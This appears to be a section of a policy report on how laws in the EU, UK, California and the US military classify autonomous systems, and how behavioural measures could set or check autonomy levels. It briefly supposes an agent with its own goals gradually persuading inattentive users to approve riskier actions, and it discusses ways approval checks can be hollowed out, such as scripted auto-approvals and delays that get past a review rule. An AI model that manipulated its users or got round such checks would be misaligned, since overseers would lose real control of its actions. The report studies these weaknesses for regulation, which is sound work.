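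A system can have a large impact and still depend on people. The application GPT-Academic reached the highest level of autonomy for actions, environment and orchestration but the lowest for human involvement, because it always consults the user. An assessor interested in independence should therefore keep the attributes separate, and would probably give little weight to actions and environment, which concern impact.

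An assessor can inspect code before release, and for many programs, without the cost and risk of running the agent. Inspection is particularly useful for finding silent supervisors, because a command that lets a user take over is in the code even if no user has ever needed it. Nate's code might also have shown orders going to a queue for contractors, but if it only called an outside service, an assessor could not have told from the code who worked there.

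However, code is a poor guide to how a system is actually used. Even when an AutoGen agent requests input after every step, a developer can include an automatic reply that lets it continue after a delay, so the code doesn't show whether the user is reading each step or has left the room. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. Their three levels cannot settle this question. In Libya, a copy of the Kargu-2's software might have confirmed that the drone could attack without a link to its operator, but it would not have shown which mode the operator selected.

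Code inspection measures granted autonomy better than exercised autonomy. Cihon and colleagues suggest comparing code scores with assessments of running agents, but have not yet done so. The comparison could expose problems that neither method would find alone. For example, if the code requires a person's approval at every step, but each logged approval arrived within a tenth of a second, a script is probably giving the approvals.

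## What existing laws use to classify autonomous systems

Lawmakers have had to classify autonomous systems without an agreed way to measure autonomy. A legal definition can depend on what the maker intends a system to do, what the system can do, or what happens while it operates. The basis a law uses determines what counts as evidence and who is likely to have it. Few laws use only one basis, and some combine two in a single sentence.

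### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to a machine-based system only if it is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Autonomy here means independence from people, and the word "designed" ties it to how the maker built the system. The threshold is very low. The Commission's guidelines on the definition exclude systems that people operate entirely by hand, but a program that produces its own output from data somebody typed in meets this requirement. Another requirement narrows the definition more, because the system must also infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act does not cover an alarm clock, which rings without anyone's help but infers nothing.

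The Act's strictest rules for permitted systems apply to high-risk systems, which it classifies mainly by intended purpose. One annex lists sensitive uses, such as filtering job applications, and covers systems "intended to be used" for them. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A company that described its product as a note-taking tool in the manual but advertised it as a way to pick the best job candidates would therefore have trouble denying that it had built a recruitment system.

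A system's autonomy has little effect on whether it is classed as high-risk. The list includes both software that rejects job applicants by itself and software that only ranks them for a recruiter. A provider can claim an exemption for a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only converts CVs to a standard format before a person reads them, but never for one that profiles people. Actual use matters only when a firm repurposes a system. For example, a firm that repurposes a general chatbot to rank applicants becomes responsible for it as the provider of a high-risk system.

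Providers must design high-risk systems to record logs and allow human oversight. Those logs would help measure exercised autonomy, but the law requires them only for systems already classed as high-risk. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

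The Act makes the level of autonomy a separate criterion only for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 51 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), such a model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must then consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's "level of autonomy and scalability", the number of users and the tools the model can access, according to Recital 111 (in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act). The Commission says that the level of autonomy "can be decisive".

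The Commission's answers and its guidelines on the definition give no unit, scale or test for measuring that level, and the Commission calls its thinking about AI agents preliminary. The criterion presumably means capacity for autonomy, since the annex groups it with benchmarks and evaluations of what a model can do. No other reading makes much sense, because a model has no user and no permissions until somebody builds a product around it. But an evaluator has to decide what to connect the model to, and the same model may be able to do far more on its own with a web browser and a command line than with neither. The Commission's AI Office has asked for outside bids to help evaluate the safety and security of agents, so a method may follow.

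### The UK's self-driving test

Under section 1 of the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle satisfies the "self-driving test" if somebody designed or adapted it "with the intention that a feature of the vehicle" will let it travel autonomously, and if it can in fact do so "safely and legally". A car without the hardware to do this therefore fails the test, whatever its maker intended.

A vehicle travels safely if it meets "an acceptably safe standard", and legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The assessment of its capability also depends on the location and circumstances of the intended travel, so the same car could pass for motorways but fail for city streets. The government must define its safety principles in a formal statement and cannot authorise any vehicle until that statement is in effect.

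The Act defines travelling autonomously by what happens on the road. The vehicle's own equipment must be controlling its motion, and nobody may be monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". A car with an attentive test driver is therefore not travelling autonomously, even if the driver does not touch the controls for 500 trips and the log of interventions is empty. The same should apply when a person watches through the car's cameras from an office, ready to brake.

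The definition depends on the watcher's purpose, which a record of behaviour might not show. On video, a nervous passenger looking at the road from the front seat can look the same as an employee with instructions to intervene. A remote worker who only responds to occasional queries from the car is probably not monitoring it in this sense, but one who watches a live feed with a stop button in reach might be. The Act leaves cases in between to the minister and the courts.

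In this report's terms, the self-driving test measures a vehicle's capacity for autonomy, so a car that passes does not lose its status because its owner insists on supervising it. The definition of autonomous travel describes the autonomy exercised during a trip, except that it counts readiness to intervene as well as intervention. None of these provisions was in force when the Act became law in May 2024, and the official online text marks the whole regulatory scheme as prospective.

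### California's change of definition

California's Vehicle Code classifies vehicles by capability. It defines autonomous technology as having the "capability to drive a vehicle without the active physical control or monitoring" of a person. A vehicle with this technology counts as autonomous only if it also meets SAE's definition of level 3, 4 or 5. This wording appears in the law *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024) and in *California SB 480 (Autonomous vehicles 2025)* (2025), both archived by AGORA.

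This definition fits unfinished cars badly, since a car that still needs a test driver seems to lack the capability. In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021), Bryant Walker Smith argues that the legislature must have meant to include them. The statute has rules for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver on board, and those rules would apply to nothing if needing a driver made a car non-autonomous. He reads "capability" as being able to drive without supervision, even if not yet safely, much as some children can drive. I find his argument about the legislature's purpose stronger than his reading of "capability", which would also cover a car that drove itself into a wall. The UK Act avoids the ambiguity by requiring the car to be capable of travelling safely.

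California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has since changed its own definition. Its earlier regulation covered test vehicles with technology that made them "capable of operation" at levels 3 to 5. The new definition, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, took effect on 28 April 2026 and covers a vehicle "capable or designed with the goal of operating" at those levels. It can therefore include a car that is designed to operate at those levels but isn't yet capable of it, which is directly relevant to disputes like the one the state had with Tesla. Under the rules, having a person supervise a test car does not change its status.

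The preceding sentence of the law still requires an autonomous vehicle to be "capable of operating" without a person's control or monitoring, so a maker could argue that a goal alone is not enough. The reference to SAE is also a problem because SAE assigns its levels by the maker's intent. A company that sells a very capable car only for supervised use could say that the car is level 2 by definition, whatever it can do.

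The UK definition joins its two conditions with "and", whereas the DMV's key sentence joins them with "or". On a straightforward reading, the two definitions give opposite results for the two kinds of car that are hardest to classify.

| Car | Passes the UK's self-driving test | Autonomous under California's 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Can drive itself safely, and its maker intends it to | Yes | Yes |
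| Can drive itself safely, but its maker intends constant supervision | No | Probably, unless SAE's reliance on intent excludes it |
| Cannot yet drive itself safely, but its maker intends it to | No | Probably, because of the design goal |
| Neither | No | No |

California's choice suits a regulator that wants to supervise testing, because cars that do not work yet may be the riskiest on the road. The UK's test is for deciding when a car is good enough for its user to stop watching the road.

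The DMV may also use "any relevant information" to classify a car, not just the manufacturer's description. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department added examples to make this clearer, namely the manufacturer's demonstrations, reports from other regulators, and media sources. An owner's video of a car driving across a city could therefore be evidence. But the rules do not specify how much weight to give such evidence, or how many unaided miles would show that a supposedly supervised car belongs at level 3.

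### Disengagement reports and what replaced them

For years California also collected the best-known public record of people intervening in automated driving. Companies with testing permits had to report each year how many miles their cars drove in autonomous mode and every "disengagement". The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, defines a disengagement under the old rules as a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take immediate control. For driverless cars, the definition also included deactivations to protect passengers or the public.

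Miles per disengagement is similar to the intervention counts that researchers use for robots, and it likewise depends on how cautious the test drivers are and how difficult the roads are.

The 2026 rules abolished these reports. The DMV says they included precautionary and routine takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety. The definition in the Assembly's paper is narrower, covering only takeovers that were necessary for safety. Companies may well have differed in which takeovers they reported, which would be another reason not to compare their totals.

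Manufacturers must report each time a test driver takes over in response to a system failure. A system failure is a malfunction that keeps the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The monthly reports include the time, the coordinates and a plain-language account of the cause. This duty began on 26 August 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect. A company must report a failure even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened if the driver had not taken over.

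Suppose a test driver takes over 12 times in 6,000 miles, three times because a sensor fails and nine times as a precaution near schools. Under the old rule, a company that reported every takeover would have reported one per 500 miles. Under the new rule, which counts only takeovers caused by a malfunction, it reports one per 2,000 miles. The car exercised the same autonomy in both cases, but the new figure is better for judging it because it is closer to how often the car needed help. However, somebody at the company has to decide what caused each takeover, and a wrong turn by software that is working as its engineers wrote it may or may not count as a malfunction.

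Driverless cars need a different record. They drove nearly half of the more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025. Companies must report their "immobilizations", in which a car stops in an active lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, either on the spot or remotely. Before this requirement, the DMV learned of these stops only from news and social media. A car that blocks the street while it waits for advice from a remote worker and then drives on by itself does not count as immobilized. The reports therefore cover remote driving after a breakdown, but not most of the help that robotaxis receive.

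The company names the level when it applies for a permit, and neither the old reports nor the new ones assign one. If the company later makes its driverless test cars capable of operating at another level, it files a form and pays $70. Records of operation still affect what the state allows. An ordinary car must cover 50,000 test miles with a driver before its maker can get a driverless permit, and a heavy truck must cover 500,000. If problems emerge later, the DMV can order a company to put a test driver back in the car, which reduces the autonomy the state grants the car but does not change its legal class.

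### Autonomous weapons

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition considers only whether the system is capable of choosing and attacking targets. A weapon that flies itself to an area but waits for a person to pick the target does not meet it.

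The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon by intent rather than capability, as one that "is intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. A weapon can meet both definitions, since a missile designed for operator-selected targets might be able to find others after launch. Reviewers then have to decide whether its capability or its intended use matters more.

The directive expressly counts a weapon as autonomous even if its operator can override it, as long as the weapon could proceed without further input. The UK has the opposite rule for cars, which are not travelling autonomously if one person is watching and ready to intervene. Both rules are defensible. A car's supervisor usually has a second or two to brake, and the law must establish who is responsible for doing so, whereas a weapon's supervisor may have no realistic chance to stop an attack that takes less time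 than that.

The definition would also be easier to apply to the Kargu-2 drone in Libya than the question that investigators and journalists argued about, because nobody would need to know which mode was on during a particular strike. If the drone can choose and attack targets without its operator, it is an autonomous weapon under the directive, even if the operator flew it by hand on every mission. The UN panel's claim about how the drones were programmed would be relevant evidence. Taken literally, the definition might also cover a landmine, which explodes under whoever steps on it with no operator involved, but the directive excludes mines by name.

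The directive binds only the US military, and international law has no equivalent. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the 128 states in the UN convention on certain conventional weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 and could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. The states did agree to start developing rules. Their mandate is "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Experts have two years to draft the text, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to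 a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026).

If that text classified weapons by what they can do, it would cover many that armies now operate by hand, and some governments would resist that. Classifying weapons by how armies use them would exclude those weapons, but the best evidence of a breach would then be the attacker's own logs.

### How the legal bases compare

| Provision | Basis of classification | Evidence required | Who supplies it |
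|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI system | Design | How the system works and what people do to run it | Provider |
| EU, high-risk system | Intended purpose, with an exception for changed use | Instructions, sales materials, technical documents | Provider, or the firm that changes the use |
| EU, systemic-risk model | Capability or impact | Training computation, evaluations, number of users | Provider, scientific panel and Commission |
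| UK, self-driving test | Intention and capability | Evidence that the vehicle can travel safely and legally in the stated conditions | Mainly the applicant |
| UK, travelling autonomously | Actual operation | Who controls the vehicle, and whether anyone is monitoring it in order to intervene | Whoever has records of the trip |
| California, autonomous vehicle | Capability or design goal | Any relevant information | Manufacturer, other agencies, media |
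| US directive, autonomous weapon | Capability after activation | Technical reviews and tests | The military and its contractors |

Only the UK's definition of autonomous travel bases classification entirely on how a vehicle actually operates, and it applies to one trip at a time. None of these provisions uses a count of interventions, or any other record of behaviour, to assign a level of autonomy.

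The laws differ in how far an outsider can challenge the maker's classification. If someone films a supposedly supervised car driving for an hour with an empty driver's seat, California's DMV can use the film as evidence to classify the car. In the UK, the same film would help to show that the car can drive itself, but the maker could answer that it never intended anyone to use the car that way. For a high-risk AI system in the EU, an advertisement from the provider would probably be more useful evidence than an hour of video.

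## Using a behavioural measure to classify a system

A behavioural measure needs to be more reliable for legal use than for research. Researchers can publish a doubtful score with caveats, but a company whose product is placed in a higher class may have to pay for tests, insurance or staff, so it has a strong reason to dispute the score.

### Requirements for a legal measure

The measure has to match the kind of autonomy the rule concerns. A rule about whether anyone checks an agent's work needs a measure of exercised autonomy, while a rule about whether people may leave a robot alone needs a measure of its capacity for autonomy.

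Different assessors also have to reach the same result, or companies will take their products to the most lenient assessor. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which discusses licences for AI agents, warns that results from different auditors are not comparable without a standard benchmark. The rule must also specify the task and the conditions, because an agent's level can change with either. The measure should be hard for makers to game, and the regulator must be able to obtain the data, either by running tests or by demanding logs.

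The table judges the main behavioural measures against these requirements.

| Measure | Kind of autonomy | Assessors agree | Task and conditions fixed | Hard to game | Source of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittman's edit distance | Unclear | No | Partly | No | Outside observation |
| Meakin's ratio | Exercised | If they count events alike | No | No | Maker's logs |
| Neglect time | Capacity | If they share a threshold | Yes | Partly | Tests |
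| Assisted evaluation | Capacity | Untested | Yes | Mostly | Tests |
| Autonomy Score | Exercised | If they share weights and task definitions | No | No | Maker's logs |
| Turn duration | Exercised | Yes | No | No | Maker's logs |
| METR's time horizon | Capacity | Mostly, on the same tasks | Yes | Mostly, if the tasks stay secret | Tests |
| Highest task complexity | Capacity | If they divide tasks into steps alike | Yes | Mostly | Tests |
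| Information measures | Self-determination | If they share variables and intervals | No | Unclear | Detailed recordings, often of internal states |
| Regularity of posting | Automation at most | If they share cut-offs | No | No | Public records |

No measure meets every requirement. Tests best meet the requirements for fixed conditions and resistance to gaming, but they show what a system can do rather than how people use it. Logs record actual use, but under conditions that users chose. A regulator can solve some of these problems by setting rules, for example by publishing one set of weights for the Autonomy Score and defining what counts as a task.

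Agreement between assessors is the easiest requirement to check, because two teams can score the same 100 logs and compare results. Even the researchers who scored agents' code, mostly by looking up settings, agreed only moderately with each other.

### How many miles a threshold requires

Suppose a law reserves its highest class for cars that need a person less than once in 10,000 miles. Let p be the chance that somebody has to intervene in any one mile. If the miles are independent, the chance of driving n miles without an intervention is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

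(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

The car therefore has to cover about 30,000 miles without an intervention to show that its rate is below one per 10,000 miles. One intervention raises the requirement to about 47,000 miles, and two raise it to about 63,000.

Requiring a car to drive 30,000 miles without an intervention is a harsh test even for good cars. A car that needs help once in 100,000 miles is ten times better than the law requires, but it still has a 26% chance of failing. Its maker would understandably want to try again. However, a car exactly at the legal limit has a 5% chance of passing each trial, so a maker that ran 14 trials and submitted only the best would have about even odds of passing. The regulator should therefore register every trial before it starts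 and count them all.

Miles are independent only if trouble in one doesn't make trouble in the others more likely. A thousand cars that each drive 30 miles on the same dry afternoon cover 30,000 miles, but those miles aren't independent because the cars share the same weather. A snowstorm the next day might make them all call for help.

The calculation also assumes that the rate stays the same, but a software update can change it. Strictly, the count of miles should restart from zero after each update. Five test cars that each drive 200 miles a day need 30 days to cover 30,000 miles, so if their maker updates the software every two weeks, no version will qualify. A company with 1,000 such cars could qualify in under four hours. A strict restart would therefore favour large fleets and discourage small companies from fixing faults.

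A regulator could instead keep using the old record when an update does not affect the driving software. For other updates, it could ask the maker to replay recorded situations through the new version. This would show whether the car still handles those situations, but it might miss new faults in unrecorded ones.

Moving to a new city causes a similar problem. Suppose a car has driven 30,000 miles in Phoenix and 3,000 in Boston without an intervention. Pooling the miles gives an upper limit of one intervention per 11,000 miles, which is low enough for the highest class. But the Boston miles alone give an upper limit of only one per 1,000. A car that needed help in Boston once every 3,000 miles on average would have a 37% chance of the same clean record there. The class should therefore be reported for a specific software version and place, as well as a specific car.

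### Three ways to use behaviour on a purchasing agent

A behavioural measure could determine a system's class, check the class its maker declared, or trigger a review when the system acts with more autonomy than declared. These uses can lead to different results for the same product.

Suppose a company markets an AI purchasing agent to offices as "approval required". The agent chooses a supplier, fills the basket and waits for approval before it pays. In one month it places 10,000 orders. Its users have set up a script that approves 9,900 of them, each within a second, and people review the other 100.

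If behaviour sets the class, the result depends on what counts as an intervention. The agent would be in a low class if every approval counted, since each order has one, but near the top if only human acts counted, since people took part in 1% of orders. Counting only human acts is the better measure of exercised autonomy, because a script's approval is not a human act. But the maker would then take on heavier duties because of its customers' habits, and might lose them the next month if a more careful customer signed up. A maker needs to know its duties before it sells the product, so a class that changes this easily is a poor basis for them.

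An inspector who uses behaviour only to check the declared class could place 300 test orders and withhold approval from all of them. If the agent never pays, the inspector can be 95% confident that it would pay without approval in fewer than 1% of similar cases. The agent passes because it does require approval, and the users' script doesn't affect the result. This check would expose a maker that lied about the approval step, but it doesn't detect that nobody is reading the requests. If the maker had supplied an "approve everything" switch, the inspector would have to decide whether to test with it on or off, and the result could change.

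The third option is to investigate when a system's behaviour doesn't match its declared level. A rule might require a review if more than 20% of approvals in a month arrive within two seconds, which is too fast for a person to read an order. This agent's figure is 99%, so it would need a review. The reviewers might find that the automatic approvals cover only cheap printer paper from a regular supplier, and change nothing. If the approvals cover equipment worth thousands, the maker could add a spending limit or declare a higher level.

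Trumpler and colleagues similarly suggest that organisations set internal limits for an agent's Autonomy Score and monitor the score while the agent runs, because a developer can adjust an agent until its score falls within a chosen range but cannot guarantee that it will stay there in use.

Triggering a review is probably the best of the three uses for an imperfect measure, because a false alarm leads to an inquiry rather than a change of legal class. It requires staff to carry out the inquiries and a cut-off that users cannot easily avoid. For example, a script that waited five seconds before approving would get around the two-second rule.

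### Certificates for a maximum level

Feng and colleagues propose a way to check declared levels before release. An "autonomy certificate" would be a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. The issuer would be a third party, such as a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. The process would work like this:

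1. The developer gives the issuer a working copy of the agent for private testing.
2. The developer also submits an "autonomy case", which is an argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher.
3. The issuer runs its own tests. If they support the case, it grants the certificate, and otherwise it asks for a new version of the agent or the case.
4. The developer stores the certificate with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents can read it.

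A new tool or working environment can invalidate the certificate, because either may affect when the agent consults its user. The developer would then have to renew it, though Feng and colleagues would allow a faster procedure for minor changes. For cars, this approach would be a compromise between restarting the count after every update and ignoring updates.

Certificates could also help people who combine several agents. A team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of only level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would find it hard to steer or debug. A developer could use the certificates to choose a workable mixture.

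It is difficult to prove that an agent's level of autonomy is no higher than claimed. Tests can show that an agent asked for approval 300 times, but they can only put an upper limit on how often it would fail to ask. An issuer could get better evidence from the payment system if that system rejects any order without an approval code. The assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues suggest is also a poor fit, because it measures an agent's capacity for autonomy, not the limit its maker has set.

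The purchasing agent could legitimately hold a level 4 certificate, since the user is an approver at level 4. A supplier's sales agent that read the certificate might then accept a strange order because it assumed a person had approved it. Feng and colleagues list meaningless approvals as an open problem at level 4. They add that an agent with its own goals could exploit inattentive users by gradually persuading them to approve riskier actions.

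### Moving liability to developers

A level of autonomy could also help decide who pays when an agent causes harm. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman et al., 2025) proposes that liability should move from users to developers as autonomy rises. The proposal is modelled on the UK's law on automated vehicles, which protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself and holds the company behind the car responsible instead. An insurer would compensate injured people quickly and could then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

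The scale has five levels and takes account of how broad the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and which outside tools it can use. At levels 1 and 2, liability stays largely with the user, and at level 5 more of it falls on the developer. Level 3 is less clear because responsibility starts to move to developers there in the summary, but users are still in charge in the main text.

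Soder and colleagues also use the levels to ask when strict liability, which holds a developer liable even if it took reasonable care, might be appropriate. They consider it unlikely to suit levels 1 to 3 and possibly appropriate at level 5. At level 4, it depends on whether safeguards, such as approval for transactions, reduce the risk enough.

If the purchasing agent ordered 400 chairs instead of 40 and a script approved the order, a court would have to decide which kind of autonomy matters. If liability depended on exercised autonomy, users could shift the cost to the developer just by not reading their orders. Soder and colleagues warn more broadly that users might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if they expected to escape liability, and conclude that neither users nor developers should escape it entirely.

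Their principle is that liability should follow the control a user can realistically exercise. A user who ignored five clear requests a day should therefore pay for the chairs, but one who received 200 an hour had little real control, even if every order came with an "approve" button. A court could use logs to help distinguish the two cases, but the logs alone would not determine the system's level of autonomy.

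Users and developers would argue over where an agent belongs on the scale. Soder and colleagues acknowledge that assigning levels to agents is still a research problem. They also acknowledge that there was little evidence of how well the UK's approach worked, because self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads. The question of liability remains open in late 2026. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still finds essential gaps, especially for the developers of AI models.

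Moving liability to developers would not release businesses that use agents from their other legal duties. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from the DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, states that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility to comply with the law.

### Objections to classifying by autonomy

One objection is that autonomy is not the same as risk. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates autonomy from agency, an agent's power to act, and describes agents that work almost entirely alone but can only read information. Such an agent could compare suppliers' prices all night without being able to buy anything. An agent that needs approval for every action might still be able to empty the company's bank account. Feng and colleagues also argue that a level 5 agent that earns money alone poses a similar risk to a level 4 agent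 that needs one simple approval to do so.

The objection rules out using autonomy as the only criterion. A regulator could combine autonomy with the harm an agent can do, as ALFUS combines human independence with the complexity of the mission. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes certifying agents separately for each task, so that permission to compare products would not include permission to pay for them. The requirements would be stricter for actions that are irreversible or involve significant sums. Autonomy would still matter because it affects how likely someone is to catch a mistake before it does harm.

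Another objection is that makers can lower a system's score by adding approval steps that are only a formality. Suppose an agent creates 80 of its 100 tasks itself and consults its user on 10 of the 100. With equal weights, its Autonomy Score is 0.85. If its maker adds an approval pop-up to 60 more tasks, the score falls to 0.55, even if every user clicks "yes" without reading.

Soder and colleagues see the incentive to add approvals as an advantage, because developers who want to avoid liability would build better controls. This holds only if the law distinguishes approvals that catch mistakes from those that don't. An inspector could test this by adding 20 orders with obvious mistakes to a company's queue, with the company's consent and with payment disabled. If users reject 18 of them, the approvals are a real check, but if they reject only one, the approvals should have almost no weight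 in the measure. Counting rejections in ordinary use would be less reliable, since a good agent gives its users few reasons to reject anything.

A complete log of purchases could also raise privacy concerns by revealing an employee's medication or a company's plans. The DRCF paper describes how UK data protection rules call for traceable logs but also require organisations to use only the data they need. To apply the two-second rule, a regulator needs only the times of each request and approval, not the item or the buyer's name. If the times triggered a review, it could ask for the full details of a small random sample. If 300 orders chosen at random included no automatic approvals, the regulator could be 95% confident that automatic approvals made up less than 1% of the total. The sample would still expose some private purchases, so the regulator would need rules on who could see them and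 for how long.

The remaining objection is that classification after release comes late. A car that needs 30,000 miles to qualify for a class must first drive them under another class, and an agent can do a lot of damage in its first month. Testing before release would help, but it has limits. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that regulators of other autonomous technology tend to certify it before use, but that an agent's behaviour can drift as it accumulates interactions.

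A regulator could use both. The maker would declare a provisional level from the design and from tests, then release the product with limited powers to a few users, and extend those powers as the record grew. UK firms suggested a similar approach to the DRCF, which reports that releasing capabilities in steps and monitoring them live could narrow the gap between fast agents and slow reviews (DRCF, 2026). This depends on regulators hearing about a product in time. In November 2026 the same regulators wrote to ministers about personal AI agents, and *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

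### Proposals from 2026

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have tied a legal duty to an agent's measured autonomy. Several proposals link duties to autonomy levels, but they usually base the level on the agent's design or permissions. For example, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng and colleagues' levels to assess agents that companies build for themselves, and requires stricter governance at higher levels. Zheng and colleagues propose a procedure in which control shifts from supervising each run to setting limits in advance as an agent's allowed level rises. A log of interventions would therefore contain less and less evidence as the level rose.

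*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) would require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each successive level. It leaves the numbers to engineers, who could derive some of them from the 3/n rule. For example, a level that allows a tenth of the previous level's failure rate needs ten times as many scenarios without a failure.

The scheme that relies most on behaviour is in *Soei* (2026), which proposes five levels of autonomy for coding agents, from L0, where the agent only suggests code and a person applies every change, to L4, where it can merge and deploy code unattended. An agent earns each level for a particular type of task by meeting targets for the evidence behind its work, such as how many of its claims about the code are verifiable. If a model upgrade or results in actual use push a metric past its limit, the agent automatically loses the level.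 Measured reliability therefore determines how much autonomy the agent gets. This reverses the usual order of behavioural classification, which would use measured autonomy to determine the maker's duties.

Governments have so far relied on other criteria. China's policy on agents, issued in May 2026, classifies them by application and potential impact, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. Agents in sensitive sectors may face registration, testing and recalls, while everyday office and entertainment agents are subject mostly to self-assessment and industry rules. The policy does touch on autonomy, calling for clear boundaries between decisions only users can make, those that need user authorisation and those agents can make alone. It doesn't specify whether a script that approves everything counts as authorisation.

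In the UK, firms told the DRCF that they would prefer duties to depend on what a system does and how much autonomy it has, rather than on whether it is labelled "agentic". The forum's discussion paper contains a five-step spectrum, which the law firm Ashurst summarises as running from "tool" through "assistant", "operator" and "collaborator" to "autonomous actor". The paper also recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must ask for approval, but none of its content is official policy. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, published in October 2026, sets out how existing law applies to personal agents.
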